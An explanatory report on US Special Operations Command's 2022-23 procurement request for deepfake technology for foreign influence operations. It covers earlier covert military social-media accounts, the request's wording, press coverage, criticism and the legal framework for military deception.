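# The US Special Operations Command wish list for deepfakes and synthetic online personas

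## Fake accounts, deepfakes and official warnings before the request

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which equips and oversees the special operations forces of all the US armed services, told industry in a public procurement document that it wanted deepfakes to influence audiences abroad. *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops*, published by the American news site The Intercept on 6 March 2023, brought the request to wide notice. The story drew attention because officials and lawmakers in Washington had called deepfakes a danger to democracy for about five years. It was also the first confirmation that the US military was exploring the technology to deceive foreign audiences, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

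A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen or someone who does not exist. In the best-known kind, software uses many images of one person to put a lifelike copy of their face onto footage of someone else. Before 2023, portraits of invented people usually came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other tries to separate them from real photographs. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so.

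The document was a broad agency announcement, an open government call for research proposals in listed areas of interest. An agency buys nothing by publishing one, and reporters tend to call the list of interests a wish list. SOCOM first issued this announcement in 2020 and added the passage on deepfakes in October 2022, in a new section on Military Information Support Operations.

### SOCOM's part in influence work online

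Military Information Support Operations (MISO) is the US military's name for what it used to call psychological operations. *Core Activities*, a page on the U.S. Special Operations Command website, defines MISO as conveying "selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately their behaviour, in the sender's favour. The definition doesn't require the message to be true or the audience to know who sent it. Influence operation is a wider term for any organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, whether openly or under a false identity.

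Much of this work belongs to the regional commands, such as Central Command (CENTCOM), whose area includes the Middle East and Central Asia. SOCOM coordinates it and supplies common tools. General Raymond Thomas, its commander at the time, told senators that SOCOM now had the mission of fielding a MISO capability that crossed regional boundaries (*Statement of General Raymond A. Thomas, III, U.S. Army*, 2019). A new Joint MISO WebOps Center would coordinate internet-based MISO around the world. His successor, General Richard Clarke, promised an industry conference in 2020 "artificial intelligence and machine learning tools specifically for information operations", according to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

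In April 2022, Clarke (2022) described SOCOM in *Statement of General Richard D. Clarke, USA* as the Defense Department's "Coordinating Authority for Internet-based MISO" and said that MISO against strategic competitors had more than doubled in three years, to over 40% of all MISO activity in fiscal year 2021. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022), regional commands pay for the staff of their own teams at the centre, while SOCOM pays for its core capabilities, assessment and management. The advisory also lists 17 actions that a senior military council approved in 2020 to bring the centre to full strength, including bringing in research and "emerging capabilities" for internet-based MISO. SOCOM therefore already had reason to look for new technology in this field well before it mentioned deepfakes.

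The Department of Defense Inspector General (2023) published a full evaluation of the centre three months after the news of the request. Investigators found that the centre had no standards for web operations and no means of enforcing any, which they attributed to too little policy and oversight from two Pentagon offices. They also recommended that the department set limits for "non-attributed" operations, in which the sender does not disclose its identity.

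### The network that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022

The American military was at first open about running websites for foreign readers. In October 2008, SOCOM advertised for a contractor to build the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, as DiResta and Perrino recount in *U.S. Influence Operations* (2022). General Dynamics Information Technology won the work in 2009, at $10 million for the first year, and ran ten news sites for readers in the Middle East, North Africa, Central Asia and elsewhere, all of which disclosed their military backing. Congress cut the funding for fiscal year 2014, after government auditors criticised the programme's unclear results and poor coordination with embassies. In late 2016 and early 2017, sites appeared that had much the same regional focus and a CENTCOM notice on their "About" pages. At nearly the same time, a set of fake accounts began linking to them.

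In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for breaking their rules on manipulation. They gave part of the data to Graphika, a company that maps online communities, and to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. *Unheard Voice* (2022), which Graphika and the Observatory published that August, describes the accounts' activity as the most extensive case of covert pro-Western influence operations on social media that open-source researchers had yet examined.

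Meta's data covered 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Twitter's covered 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, some of which belonged to the openly American web initiative. The researchers set those accounts aside and sorted the remaining covert ones into four campaigns, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. Together the four campaigns had 69 Twitter accounts.

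The people behind the accounts posed as locals and independent news outlets. They praised American aid and attacked Russia, China and Iran. Intergazeta, a sham outlet for Central Asia, copied articles from the BBC Russian Service with small changes and ran stiff word-for-word translations from English. An account in the Afghan group tweeted that bodies of Afghan refugees were coming back from Iran with organs missing, and linked to a video from a site that names CENTCOM as its sponsor. Four accounts in the Iranian group supported Iran's hardliners, and the researchers could not tell why. Accounts in three of the groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a strong sign of automation.

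It took longer to establish who ran the accounts. In August 2022 Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin" and Meta named the United States, but neither company named an organisation. Graphika and Stanford, who had no access to the companies' technical evidence, declined to attribute the covert accounts to anyone. Their strongest clue was a Twitter account named "Discoverer" in Arabic, whose profile until May 2021 gave its location as Florida and said it belonged to CENTCOM. Its owner later removed the statement about CENTCOM, and the account used a generated face that also appeared on a Facebook page presented as an Iraqi man's.

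Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) went further that November, reporting links between the accounts and "individuals associated with the US military", although the operators had tried to hide who they were. That wording does not name a command or state that anyone ordered the work. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the link. In September it had told the commands that run psychological operations to provide a detailed account of their activities, according to The Washington Times (2022), citing The Washington Post. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but cautioned against assuming that his department was behind the accounts, Malay Mail (2022) reported.

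Few people paid the accounts any attention. The average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. About 22,000 accounts followed at least one of the Facebook pages, and the operators spent about $2,500 on advertising on Meta's platforms. Some of those followers were probably fake too, since the Central Asian pages gained thousands within weeks and then lost many of them. But two videos drew hundreds of thousands of views each. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other was an apolitical news clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

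Likes and retweets are a poor measure of persuasion, but a message that hardly anyone sees cannot change many minds. DiResta and Perrino concluded that the covert work had damaged the United States' moral standing and brought almost no benefit. The two most-followed Twitter accounts in the data were open about their connection to the US military.

Machine learning played a small part in this. Several accounts in the Afghan and Middle Eastern groups used profile pictures that a GAN had probably generated. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory recognised them by features common to such pictures at the time: eyes in exactly the same central position from one image to the next, blurred backgrounds, and glitches around teeth and ears. Other operators altered photographs without a GAN. One doctored a picture of a Puerto Rican actor, and another put a new face on the body of a man from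 a fashion blog. The study describes no deepfake video. These were ordinary fake accounts run by people or simple scheduling software, and some had generated portraits. A fuller synthetic persona, an invented internet user whose video, voice or posts also come from software, would be considerably more advanced.

### Twitter's help, and a campaign against a vaccine

In December 2022 The Intercept published an investigation by the journalist Lee Fang, who had obtained internal Twitter emails after Elon Musk bought the company. *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, a later republication of the piece, traces Twitter's help to the military to 26 July 2017, when a CENTCOM official, Nathaniel Kahler, sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts that the command used "to amplify certain messages". Twitter's systems for catching terrorist propaganda and spam had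 been flagging some of them. Kahler asked for a blue verification tick for one account and a place on a "whitelist" for the others. Twitter staff applied a special tag the same day. An engineer told Fang that the tag gave the accounts the privileges of verification, including protection from automated spam flags, without the visible tick.

Kahler had said that all the accounts would declare their link to the US government, but many later stopped doing so. One of these was the "Discoverer" account, which ties Kahler's list directly to the network that Graphika and Stanford studied. Twitter executives knew of the problem by 2020, when the company's deputy general counsel wrote that the Pentagon seemed to have used "poor tradecraft" in setting up accounts. Many of the accounts still stayed online for at least another year. Fang acknowledges that his evidence is limited because he had three days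 and a lawyer ran the searches for him.

The request to Twitter that Fang documents came from CENTCOM, and SOCOM appears in it only as an office that could supply more paperwork, although the March 2023 article in The Intercept says that SOCOM persuaded Twitter to permit the accounts. The Graphika and Stanford study did not identify who ran the covert accounts, but the same article credits researchers with finding that Pentagon contractors used the generated faces. The study covered 146 Twitter accounts, 24 more that Twitter added the day before publication, and 83 accounts, pages and groups from Meta, not the "thousands of accounts" that Fang describes.

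The military could legally hide its authorship in some cases. A 2006 Pentagon memorandum, which Fang quotes, told commands to "openly acknowledge U.S. involvement" online. A commander could withhold that acknowledgement if operations made it impossible, but only in the war on terror or under specific orders from the secretary of defence. In 2019 Congress affirmed the military's authority to conduct clandestine psychological operations to counter Russian, Chinese and other disinformation. An unnamed defence official told the Washington Post that commanders "got really excited" by the change.

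A more serious case was still secret when the deepfake request became news. In June 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn people in the Philippines against China's Covid-19 vaccine. The operators posed as Filipinos, and the campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East before it ended in 2021. The campaign could have harmed the health of people in a friendly country. Meta had said in 2022 that it removed some of the network's pandemic posts for breaking its misinformation rules, but it gave no details that would connect them with the campaign Reuters described.

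### What officials said about deepfakes

Most American warnings before March 2023 were about what foreign adversaries might do with deepfakes. A smaller number were about the loss of public trust in recordings, a concern that applies no matter who makes the deepfakes.

Senator Marco Rubio and William Evanina had an early exchange about deepfakes on 15 May 2018, at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2018) on Evanina's nomination to lead the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Rubio called deepfakes "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies". According to Courthouse News' *Rubio Concerns Over Nefarious Use of Tech Dominate Hearing*, he wanted the intelligence agencies to deal with them before that November's elections. The Intercept later wrote that Evanina reassured him that the agencies were working on the threat. Broadcasting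 & Cable's *Rubio*, a report from the time, adds that Evanina said he had not heard the term and that Rubio had to explain it. The concern at the hearing therefore came more from a senator than from the intelligence community, and it was about foreign attacks.

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, raised the subject before the same committee in January 2019. According to Nextgov's *AI, Deepfakes and the Other Tech Threats That Vex Intel Leaders* (2019), he listed deepfakes with artificial intelligence, cloud computing and the biosciences as technologies that would "change our way of life", and warned that adversaries "are likely to make use of these things, too". His warning was about competition and did not treat deepfakes as a technology that no government should use.

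The letters that Rubio and Senator Mark Warner sent to 11 social media companies in October 2019 contain both kinds of argument. *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), a press release from Warner's office, presents the request for industry standards as a response to foreign threats. But the passage quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers Press Social Media Giants to Confront Deepfake Threats* (2019) does not mention foreigners. The senators wrote that if people can no longer trust recorded events or images, "it will have a corrosive impact ...". An American forgery could do the same damage as a Russian one, particularly if it made its way back to American audiences, so this statement is the hardest to reconcile with SOCOM's later request.

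In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress also required the director of national intelligence to report on how foreign governments were using, or might use, deepfakes (termed "machine-manipulated media" in the act). The term covers video, images and audio generated or substantially altered with machine learning, including depictions of people who do not exist, such as the generated portraits in the 2022 network. According to The Intercept, Congress told the Pentagon in the act for fiscal year 2021 to assess the threat from "foreign government and non-state actors" who make or use such media, including in information warfare.

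The military was also paying for defences against deepfakes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range technology research, had spent tens of millions of dollars on ways to detect forged imagery, according to a 2018 news report that The Intercept cites. SOCOM itself had sought tools for spotting influence campaigns that used deepfakes. Making deepfakes can help with detection, since developers need forgeries to test a detector, but in the 2022 amendment SOCOM asked for deepfakes to use on an audience.

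Some researchers outside government had begun to consider American use of deepfakes. *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, which Brookings published in January 2023, proposed a code of conduct for democratic governments and a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which many agencies would weigh the benefits before anyone used a deepfake against a high-profile target. By then, SOCOM's amended announcement had been public for about three months.

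## What the procurement document asked for

SOCOM's request for deepfakes takes up 25 words of a 23-page announcement, most of which is about sensors, radios, night vision and vehicles. The Intercept published the full text, titled USSOCOM-BAAST-2020, Amendment 3 and dated 15 February 2023, as *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023).

### How the announcement changed, 2020 to 2023

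SOCOM's science and technology directorate first posted the announcement on 21 April 2020, according to HigherGov's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025), a page on a site that tracks government contracts. The announcement had six areas of interest, including "next generation effects". In military language, an effect is whatever a weapon or other tool does to its target. In *Science & Technology Engagements & Opportunities*, a 2020 slide presentation to industry, the directorate's head, Lisa Sanders, described this area as one for weapons, ammunition, precision munitions and "devices for scalable effects". SOCOM doesn't seem to have had influence work in mind at this stage. Soldier Systems Daily's *USSOCOM Issues 5-Year Science & Technology Broad Area Announcement*, a trade report on the first version, gives a list of core special operations missions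 that leaves out MISO, which is on the list in Amendment 3.

By 2022 the effects area had moved away from munitions. Sanders's slides for that year, *Science & Technology Overview*, describe it as "non-kinetic effects", meaning those achieved without bullets or explosives, in support of SOCOM's "offensive capabilities". The directorate was phasing out its grenade and breaching-round projects. It listed new projects in electromagnetic warfare and offensive cyber operations, but none in MISO.

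The Intercept dates the passage on deepfakes to October 2022. SOCOM issued Amendment 2 on 18 October, but the official record of changes, in SOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2023), does not list the sections that amendment revised, so the date cannot be confirmed from the record alone. The entry for Amendment 3, which SOCOM posted on 22 February 2023, supports the October date indirectly. It lists only two updated sections, the closing date and the submission instructions. The passage on deepfakes is in neither, so it was probably already there.

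The Intercept gives the heading of the new section as "Advanced technologies for use in Military Information Support Operations (MISO)", whereas the heading in Amendment 3 is only "Military Information Support Operations (MISO)". The longer heading may come from Amendment 2. The Intercept's quotations from the section match Amendment 3 word for word, so the discrepancy hardly matters for what SOCOM wanted. SOCOM uploaded Amendment 3 with a date of February 2022 in the file name and corrected it only on 20 March 2023, so a copy saved in the week of the news appears to be eight months older than the deepfake request.

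The Intercept wrote that SOCOM had released the new wish list "quietly". That is fair if it means SOCOM did not advertise the new section, but the announcement was on the government's public contracting site all along. Soldier Systems Daily covered an updated version and recommended it to small companies as a way into defence work, but did not mention deepfakes.

### The passage on influence operations

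SOCOM opens section 4.3.1.4, a passage of about 140 words, by asking for technologies for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". The last term is surprising because Congress had backed clandestine psychological operations in 2019 as a way to counter disinformation. SOCOM wants the technologies to work both for small teams in the field ("at the tactical edge") and across a whole campaign.

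Three items follow:

- The first is a tool to collect data from public sources, such as social media and local media, so that MISO staff can "craft and direct" influence operations and messages.
- The second is "a next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology", which SOCOM wanted in order to generate messages and influence operations through "non-traditional channels".
- The third is a means to "takeover" devices in the Internet of Things, the household and industrial objects that connect to the internet, and to collect data from local people. Staff would sift the data to learn which messages might be "popular and accepted".

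All three items are for use in "peer/near peer environments", where the United States faces a rival of roughly comparable military strength. In Pentagon usage, this generally means China or Russia, but SOCOM named no country. The items are aimed at "local populaces", a term that includes ordinary civilians.

SOCOM did not explain how the items would fit together, although their stated purposes suggest an order. Suppose a team wants to turn the people of a coastal city against a rival power's plan to lease the port. Software gathers local posts and news stories and shows that residents talk mostly about jobs. Data from connected devices then help the team judge whether a message about foreign dock workers would work better than one about foreign troops. The deepfake software produces the chosen message, perhaps a fake recording of a port official admitting that local crews will lose their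 work. The team watches public posts for a reaction and adjusts the next message.

In this sequence, the deepfake is only the production stage, and the other two items are for learning about the audience. The item on connected devices is more than twice as long as the one on deepfakes. It might also affect more people, because the team would have to collect data from many residents, including those who never see the deepfake.

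The passage contains no request for a way to measure whether a message worked. The closest request is in a section on sensors, where SOCOM wanted equipment that could read people's physical and behavioural signals from up to eight feet away, "measure response rates" and help determine "overall campaign effectiveness". It did not specify what kind of campaign.

SOCOM also did not define "non-traditional channels". The Decoder's *Deepfakes to be used by US military for propaganda* took the phrase to mean social media. That is possible, but by 2023 the US military had been running social media accounts for years. SOCOM's announcement also asked for small drones and ground vehicles that could broadcast radio and television, send messages to mobile phones and connected devices, play sound through loudspeakers and project holograms. These would fit the phrase at least as well, although SOCOM did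 not connect them with deepfakes.

### Whether the request could be defensive

It is reasonable to ask whether this request was for defence, since forgeries are also useful for testing detectors. The opening line alone is slightly ambiguous, because a technology "for" disinformation campaigns could conceivably be meant to counter them.

The rest of the passage rules that out. SOCOM wanted to "generate", "craft", "direct" and "promote" messages, and did not ask anywhere in the 23 pages for a way to detect deepfakes or prove that a recording is genuine. The passage's position is further evidence. SOCOM placed it among the effects, next to offensive cyber tools and directed-energy weapons, which disable a target with concentrated energy such as a laser beam. Cyber defence is in a different part of the announcement, with networks and data. SOCOM introduced the effects area by describing its main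 goal as a system that lets an operator tailor the effects "directed onto a target", from incapacitation upwards.

The passage also comes under the heading of "disruptive" technologies, by which SOCOM meant anything likely to be a "game changer" rather than an incremental improvement to existing equipment. The word is less sinister than it sounds, since SOCOM applied it to navigation without satellites too.

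The request to "generate messages" with deepfake technology covers honest uses as well as deceptive ones. An American commander could record a speech in English and have software produce a version in the local language, with matching lip movements and a clear statement of who made it. The phrase "other similar technology" is broad enough to include that. But SOCOM did not limit the item to messages that disclose their source, and it put "digital deception" in the opening line.

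### From a one-page chart to a contract

SOCOM explains in its public notice that federal purchasing rules allow an agency to use a broad agency announcement for research, and for development that isn't tied to a specific system. In Amendment 3, it accordingly asked for proposals at technology readiness levels 2 to 6, on a scale that runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment proven in use. At level 2 someone has formulated an application but may have no proof that it would work, and at level 6 a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. Each project should cost between $3 million and $15 million in total and reach level 6 within 24 to 60 months. A company could propose something outside these limits if it gave reasons, but SOCOM might not consider it.

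Those sums are significant for this part of SOCOM. The effects area had about $16 million in fiscal year 2022, out of a science and technology budget of $146.5 million, according to Sanders. A separate programme for MISO equipment, which included loudspeakers, printing and portable broadcasting sets, had research and development funding of $3.17 million that year and $5.37 million the next, according to slides SOCOM prepared for industry in 2022. One deepfake project at the lowest price would have cost about as much as a year of research on all that equipment. However, the announcement sets aside no money for deepfakes, and the price range applies to every technology in it.

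It helps to follow an imaginary company that read the announcement in April 2023 and had an idea for generating video in minor languages:

1. The company fills in a form on SOCOM's website and submits a "quad chart", a single page in four parts that covers the idea and its use to special operations forces, the team, the cost by year and the schedule. It may add one page of technical detail.
2. SOCOM reviews charts that arrive by 31 May in a period from 1 June to 31 August, though it may look at any submission earlier. If reviewers like the chart, they ask for a white paper within 30 days.
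3. In the white paper, which may not exceed five pages, the company describes its technical approach, the risks, its staff and a rough cost. SOCOM takes about another 30 days to evaluate it.
4. If the white paper succeeds, SOCOM invites a full proposal, and only that can lead to an award.

An applicant could fail at any stage for reasons unrelated to its idea. SOCOM gave the most weight to the chance that a technology would move into an established military programme with a formal requirement and funding. It also warned that "higher Command priorities" might prevent any awards. Even if everything went well, the company was unlikely to sign a contract before the autumn of 2023. It would then have had a working prototype between late 2025 and late 2028, still some way from being ready for troops to use.

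For that last stage, SOCOM set a target of getting the technologies to its forces "within the next five to seven years". The first version, from 2020, used the same phrase, so it could mean 2025 to 2027 or, counted from Amendment 3, 2028 to 2030. SOCOM did not specify which. Either way, it was asking for deepfakes well before it expected to use them, and the announcement is evidence of intent rather than of a capability.

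A company submitting a white paper would not have had to answer any questions about law or ethics. SOCOM listed four criteria for judging the papers: importance to its programmes, technical merit, schedule and available funds. None of them concerns whether using a deepfake would be lawful, who would have to approve it, or how to keep it from reaching Americans. The only rules of conduct in the announcement protect the purchasing process, such as the requirement that contractors who help with the review sign non-disclosure and conflict-of-interest statements. The Intercept also noted that SOCOM had not addressed the legality of military deepfakes.

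Despite this omission, SOCOM may have planned to review its use of deepfakes, since Pentagon policy on military messages applies to an operation however the research call for its tools was worded. But the Inspector General found that the centre for internet-based MISO had no web standards to enforce, so a developer could not safely assume that someone else would settle these questions later. SOCOM could have asked for safeguards at the design stage, such as a hidden mark that would let the government identify its own forgeries, but it did not.

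### How the press described it

The Intercept's article is accurate on the main point, but in several places it is more specific than Amendment 3. SOCOM wanted deepfake technology for influence operations abroad, and it used the words "deception" and "disinformation".

SOCOM did not mention video, although it is the most widely repeated example. The request's wording applies equally to video, a cloned voice on the radio or a forged photograph, and audio might be more practical for a team with a loudspeaker or a weak data connection. The Intercept wrote that SOCOM was preparing campaigns "using deepfake videos" and that special forces would use "faked footage". When The Intercept (2024) reported on a separate request from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the part of SOCOM that runs its most secret missions, it again described the 2023 request as one for video deepfakes.

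On connected devices, the article refers to "hacking" and the ability to "eavesdrop". "Hacking" fairly describes taking over other people's devices. "Eavesdrop" goes a little further, because SOCOM wrote only of "data and information" and did not mention microphones or conversations. Data could also mean a record of when a household's television is on. But SOCOM set no limit on what it might collect, so the article's reading is possible.

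The article opens by saying that SOCOM "is gearing up to conduct" deepfake campaigns, which also makes the project sound closer than the announcement's terms suggest. Other outlets went further. The Decoder called the document an RFP, or request for proposals, which in SOCOM's process comes only after a successful white paper, and its headline presented the use of deepfakes as settled. Wolverton (2023), in *Pentagon Developing Deepfakes to Deceive the Public*, changed The Intercept's "federal contracting documents" to "contracts with the federal government" and referred to activities that SOCOM was already carrying on overseas. Amendment 3 names no contractor, records no award, and is not evidence that any such activities were under way.

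Amendment 3 also does not mention synthetic online personas. A company could have offered deepfake software for making them, but SOCOM did not ask for it. JSOC later made the detailed request for such personas.

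## Criticism and defence of the request in 2023

The first public critics of the request were two researchers quoted in The Intercept's original article. Chris Meserole, who led work on artificial intelligence at Brookings, a Washington research institute, said that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire" on disinformation. He thought the harm from deepfakes went well beyond the people they deceive, because once convincing forgeries are common, viewers start to doubt genuine recordings too, and a democracy needs its citizens to agree on at least some facts. He did not reject every military use, but he wanted "review and oversight" if the armed forces and intelligence agencies were going to use deepfakes in targeted operations.

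Max Rizzuto, who studied deepfakes at the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, worried that a forgery in a "nontraditional media environment" could spread far before any local authority rebuked it. He also said that deepfakes had more in common with "conversations around nuclear nonproliferation" than with other content that platforms moderate. The comparison is limited because inspectors can measure uranium and count centrifuges, whereas Brookings estimated that the hardware to make deepfake videos at scale might cost no more than $10,000, and the code was free. Governments could promise not to use deepfakes, but checking that they had kept the promise would be very hard.

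SOCOM did not respond to The Intercept. Marcus's *US special forces may use deepfake technology for psy-ops, report says*, in the British newspaper The Independent, repeated Meserole's warning about trust but left out his remark on oversight, which made Meserole sound opposed to any use of deepfakes. Among conservative outlets, TheBlaze's *US Special Forces to use 'deep fake' disinformation propaganda to 'influence operations'* included the remark on oversight. Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Special Forces Plan To Utilize ‘Deep Fake’ Technology In ‘Influence’ Ops* connected the request to a complaint about the State Department, which had helped fund a British group that rated mostly conservative news sites as the riskiest for disinformation. Sandboxx's *US Special Operations Command wants to use “deep fakes” as a weapon*, written for military readers, added that many people in special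 operations thought the Pentagon neglected influence work. None of these outlets printed a reply from SOCOM.

Congress could have asked about the request on 7 March, the day after the story, when SOCOM's new commander, General Bryan Fenton, testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations* (2023). Nobody mentioned deepfakes in the open session, though senators may have raised them in the closed session that followed. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised SOCOM's "wish list", but she meant $656 million of spending that SOCOM had requested on top of its regular budget the year before. Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked about disinformation and complained that the Pentagon's strategy for information operations was more than a year late. SOCOM had asked for deepfakes before the department had finished this strategy, which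 might have covered them. There is no known public statement on the request from Congress or the Pentagon in 2023.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made the most direct demand that spring, in a letter to the secretaries of defence and state. The letter, *U.S. Government Should Reject Deepfakes in Foreign Affairs*, called on them to withdraw SOCOM's announcement and reissue it without deepfakes, end all programmes for using deepfakes in foreign influence, promise publicly never to use them against adversaries or allies, and seek a global agreement against them. Neither department is known to have answered.

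### The charge of hypocrisy

The Intercept introduced its story with a reminder that the government had "spent years warning" about deepfakes. The implied argument was that the government had called deepfakes a threat to democracy but objected only to other countries using them, since one of its own commands now wanted to do so. The Intercept made the argument openly in 2024, noting that three US security agencies had issued another warning about deepfakes in September 2023, six months after the news of the request.

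The charge of inconsistency depends on what the officials had objected to. If they objected to foreign governments deceiving American voters, using a deepfake against an enemy army doesn't contradict that. A forged order that sends a tank battalion down the wrong road doesn't interfere with anyone's vote, and armies have always tried to mislead each other.

But this defence fits SOCOM's request badly. SOCOM wanted to influence "local populaces", listed "disinformation campaigns" among the purposes, and did not limit these efforts to wartime. A deepfake that turned a foreign town against its mayor would be much closer to what Senator Rubio feared for the United States in 2018. SOCOM did not publicly argue that deceiving civilians is acceptable when the target is an authoritarian rival or the cause is good enough, which would be a much more contentious claim than the one about enemy soldiers.

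Senators Warner and Rubio had warned in 2019 of a loss of public trust. That loss depends on how many people see a forgery, whoever makes it, so a fake radio message to one battalion would do less damage than a fake video on social media. A reputation for forgery would also hurt the United States in particular. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, law professors cited by Brookings, use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that deepfakes give to people caught on genuine recordings, who can now claim the recordings are fake. If Washington released a real video of a massacre, the government responsible could cite SOCOM's announcement as a reason to doubt it.

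Public Citizen put more weight on consequences than on consistency. It accepted that tricking enemy troops with false orders could swing a battle, but argued that "there won't be unilateral use" and that adversaries would turn the same technology on American society. Adversaries, however, were already using deepfakes. In March 2022, months before SOCOM added its request, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared on a Ukrainian news site. American restraint would not have prevented that. The stronger part of Public Citizen's case is that restraint might make an international agreement easier to reach, since the United States could hardly lead a campaign for a ban while buying the technology.

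### An Army lawyer's defence of wartime use

Major John Tramazzo gave the fullest reply to the charge that summer, in an article he wrote in a personal capacity for the Modern War Institute. Tramazzo was an Army lawyer who taught the law of armed conflict at the US Naval War College and had earlier been a legal adviser within JSOC. He did not find SOCOM's interest "entirely scandalous", because the military researches many things and SOCOM often tries new technology first. But he complained that there had been little open debate about whether to use deepfakes, and that senior leaders might not understand the legal and policy problems.

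He sorted deepfakes into five categories, according to whom they show and whether that person agreed:

| Category | Military example in Tramazzo's article |
|---|---|
| Living person, no consent | A leader of Islamic State or al-Qaeda appears to say things that confuse fighters or discourage recruits |
| Living person, consent | A battlefield commander appears to be in several places at once |
| Dead person, no consent | Osama bin Laden appears to criticise al-Qaeda's ordinary fighters |
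| Dead person, consent | A president killed in wartime goes on appearing in the news, with permission given in advance |
| Invented person or event | No proposed American use; the examples are Russian and Chinese |

Tramazzo's examples of the last category were the pro-Kremlin website Ukraine Today, whose bloggers had computer-generated faces, and a Chinese-run series of videos with fake American newsreaders. This category is closest to the synthetic personas that JSOC later requested. Tramazzo called it "worthy of special attention" but gave no case in which the United States should use it.

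The categories help identify particular problems. For example, a deepfake of a dead enemy could break the customary rule against degrading the dead. But the categories don't show who is being deceived, which matters at least as much. Tramazzo imagined a deepfake of President Zelenskyy issuing guidance and congratulating his soldiers after his death. It would deceive all Ukrainians as well as Russia, and Ukrainians would not know that they had lost their elected president. Zelenskyy's consent would not settle whether that was acceptable.

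Tramazzo based his conclusion on a different distinction, between armed conflict and competition short of it. He argued that in war deepfakes could confuse an enemy, protect moving troops and save lives, so the United States "must not forgo the opportunity" to develop them. Short of war, he thought the risk of adding to "information chaos" outweighed any benefit. American influence then depends on other countries believing what the United States says, and he wanted the military to follow the example of General Laura Richardson, the head of US Southern Command, who had vowed to tell the truth.

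Tramazzo's line is sensible, but the wording of SOCOM's request allows uses that would cross it. SOCOM wanted deepfakes for "peer/near peer environments", and in 2023 the United States was not at war with China or Russia. Buying the technology in peacetime is consistent with Tramazzo's view, since a tool takes years to develop, but using it on a Chinese or Russian audience before a war would not be. The line is also hard to apply to terrorist groups. A fake Islamic State video meant to put off recruits would be part of an armed conflict, yet many of its viewers would be civilians in countries at peace.

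### What the law permits

The law of armed conflict allows much deception. Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war, including misinformation, camouflage and decoys. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading enemies to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which permit ruses and forbid killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously".

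If American forces broadcast a deepfake of an enemy general ordering his troops to leave a town, and then attacked the troops on the road, that would be a ruse. If the deepfake instead showed an American general offering a truce, and the Americans shot the enemy officers who came out to negotiate, that would be perfidy, because the officers had been led to expect protection. This would be true even if the software were the same and the American general had consented to the video.

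The protocol also bans threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise a civilian population. This would rule out some deepfakes, but ordinary wartime propaganda is generally lawful. These rules do not apply outside armed conflict. International law still forbids one state from coercing another in its internal affairs, but states disagree about when online influence amounts to coercion. The Intercept called the legality of military deepfakes in a conflict "an open question", though the law is less settled on peacetime influence campaigns than on battlefield deception.

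The US National Security Act defines a covert action as an activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. Such an action requires a written finding by the president and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. The act exempts "traditional" military activities, but lawyers had long argued over how that phrase applied to the internet.

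Congress settled much of that argument in the defence act it passed in 2018. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code now treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. Tramazzo thought this would probably exempt deepfakes that support a military campaign. A deepfake on the radio might fall outside "cyberspace", but the 2019 provision on clandestine psychological operations gave the same status to secret military operations in the wider "information environment". Fenton was using a legal term when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that SOCOM's information work was "a traditional military activity".

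Both provisions explicitly cover operations short of hostilities, so Congress has allowed secret influence work in the circumstances where Tramazzo advised against deepfakes. An operation still needs approval from the proper military or civilian authority, and the defence committees are entitled to briefings. But SOCOM would not necessarily need the president's signature to publish a deepfake in a country at peace with the United States.

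The rules on influencing American audiences are weaker than people often assume. The National Security Act bans covert action intended to influence US politics, public opinion or media, but traditional military activities do not count as covert action, so the ban does not cover them. Another statute forbids the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda "within the United States" without specific authority. The better-known Smith-Mundt Act restricts the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters, not the Pentagon.

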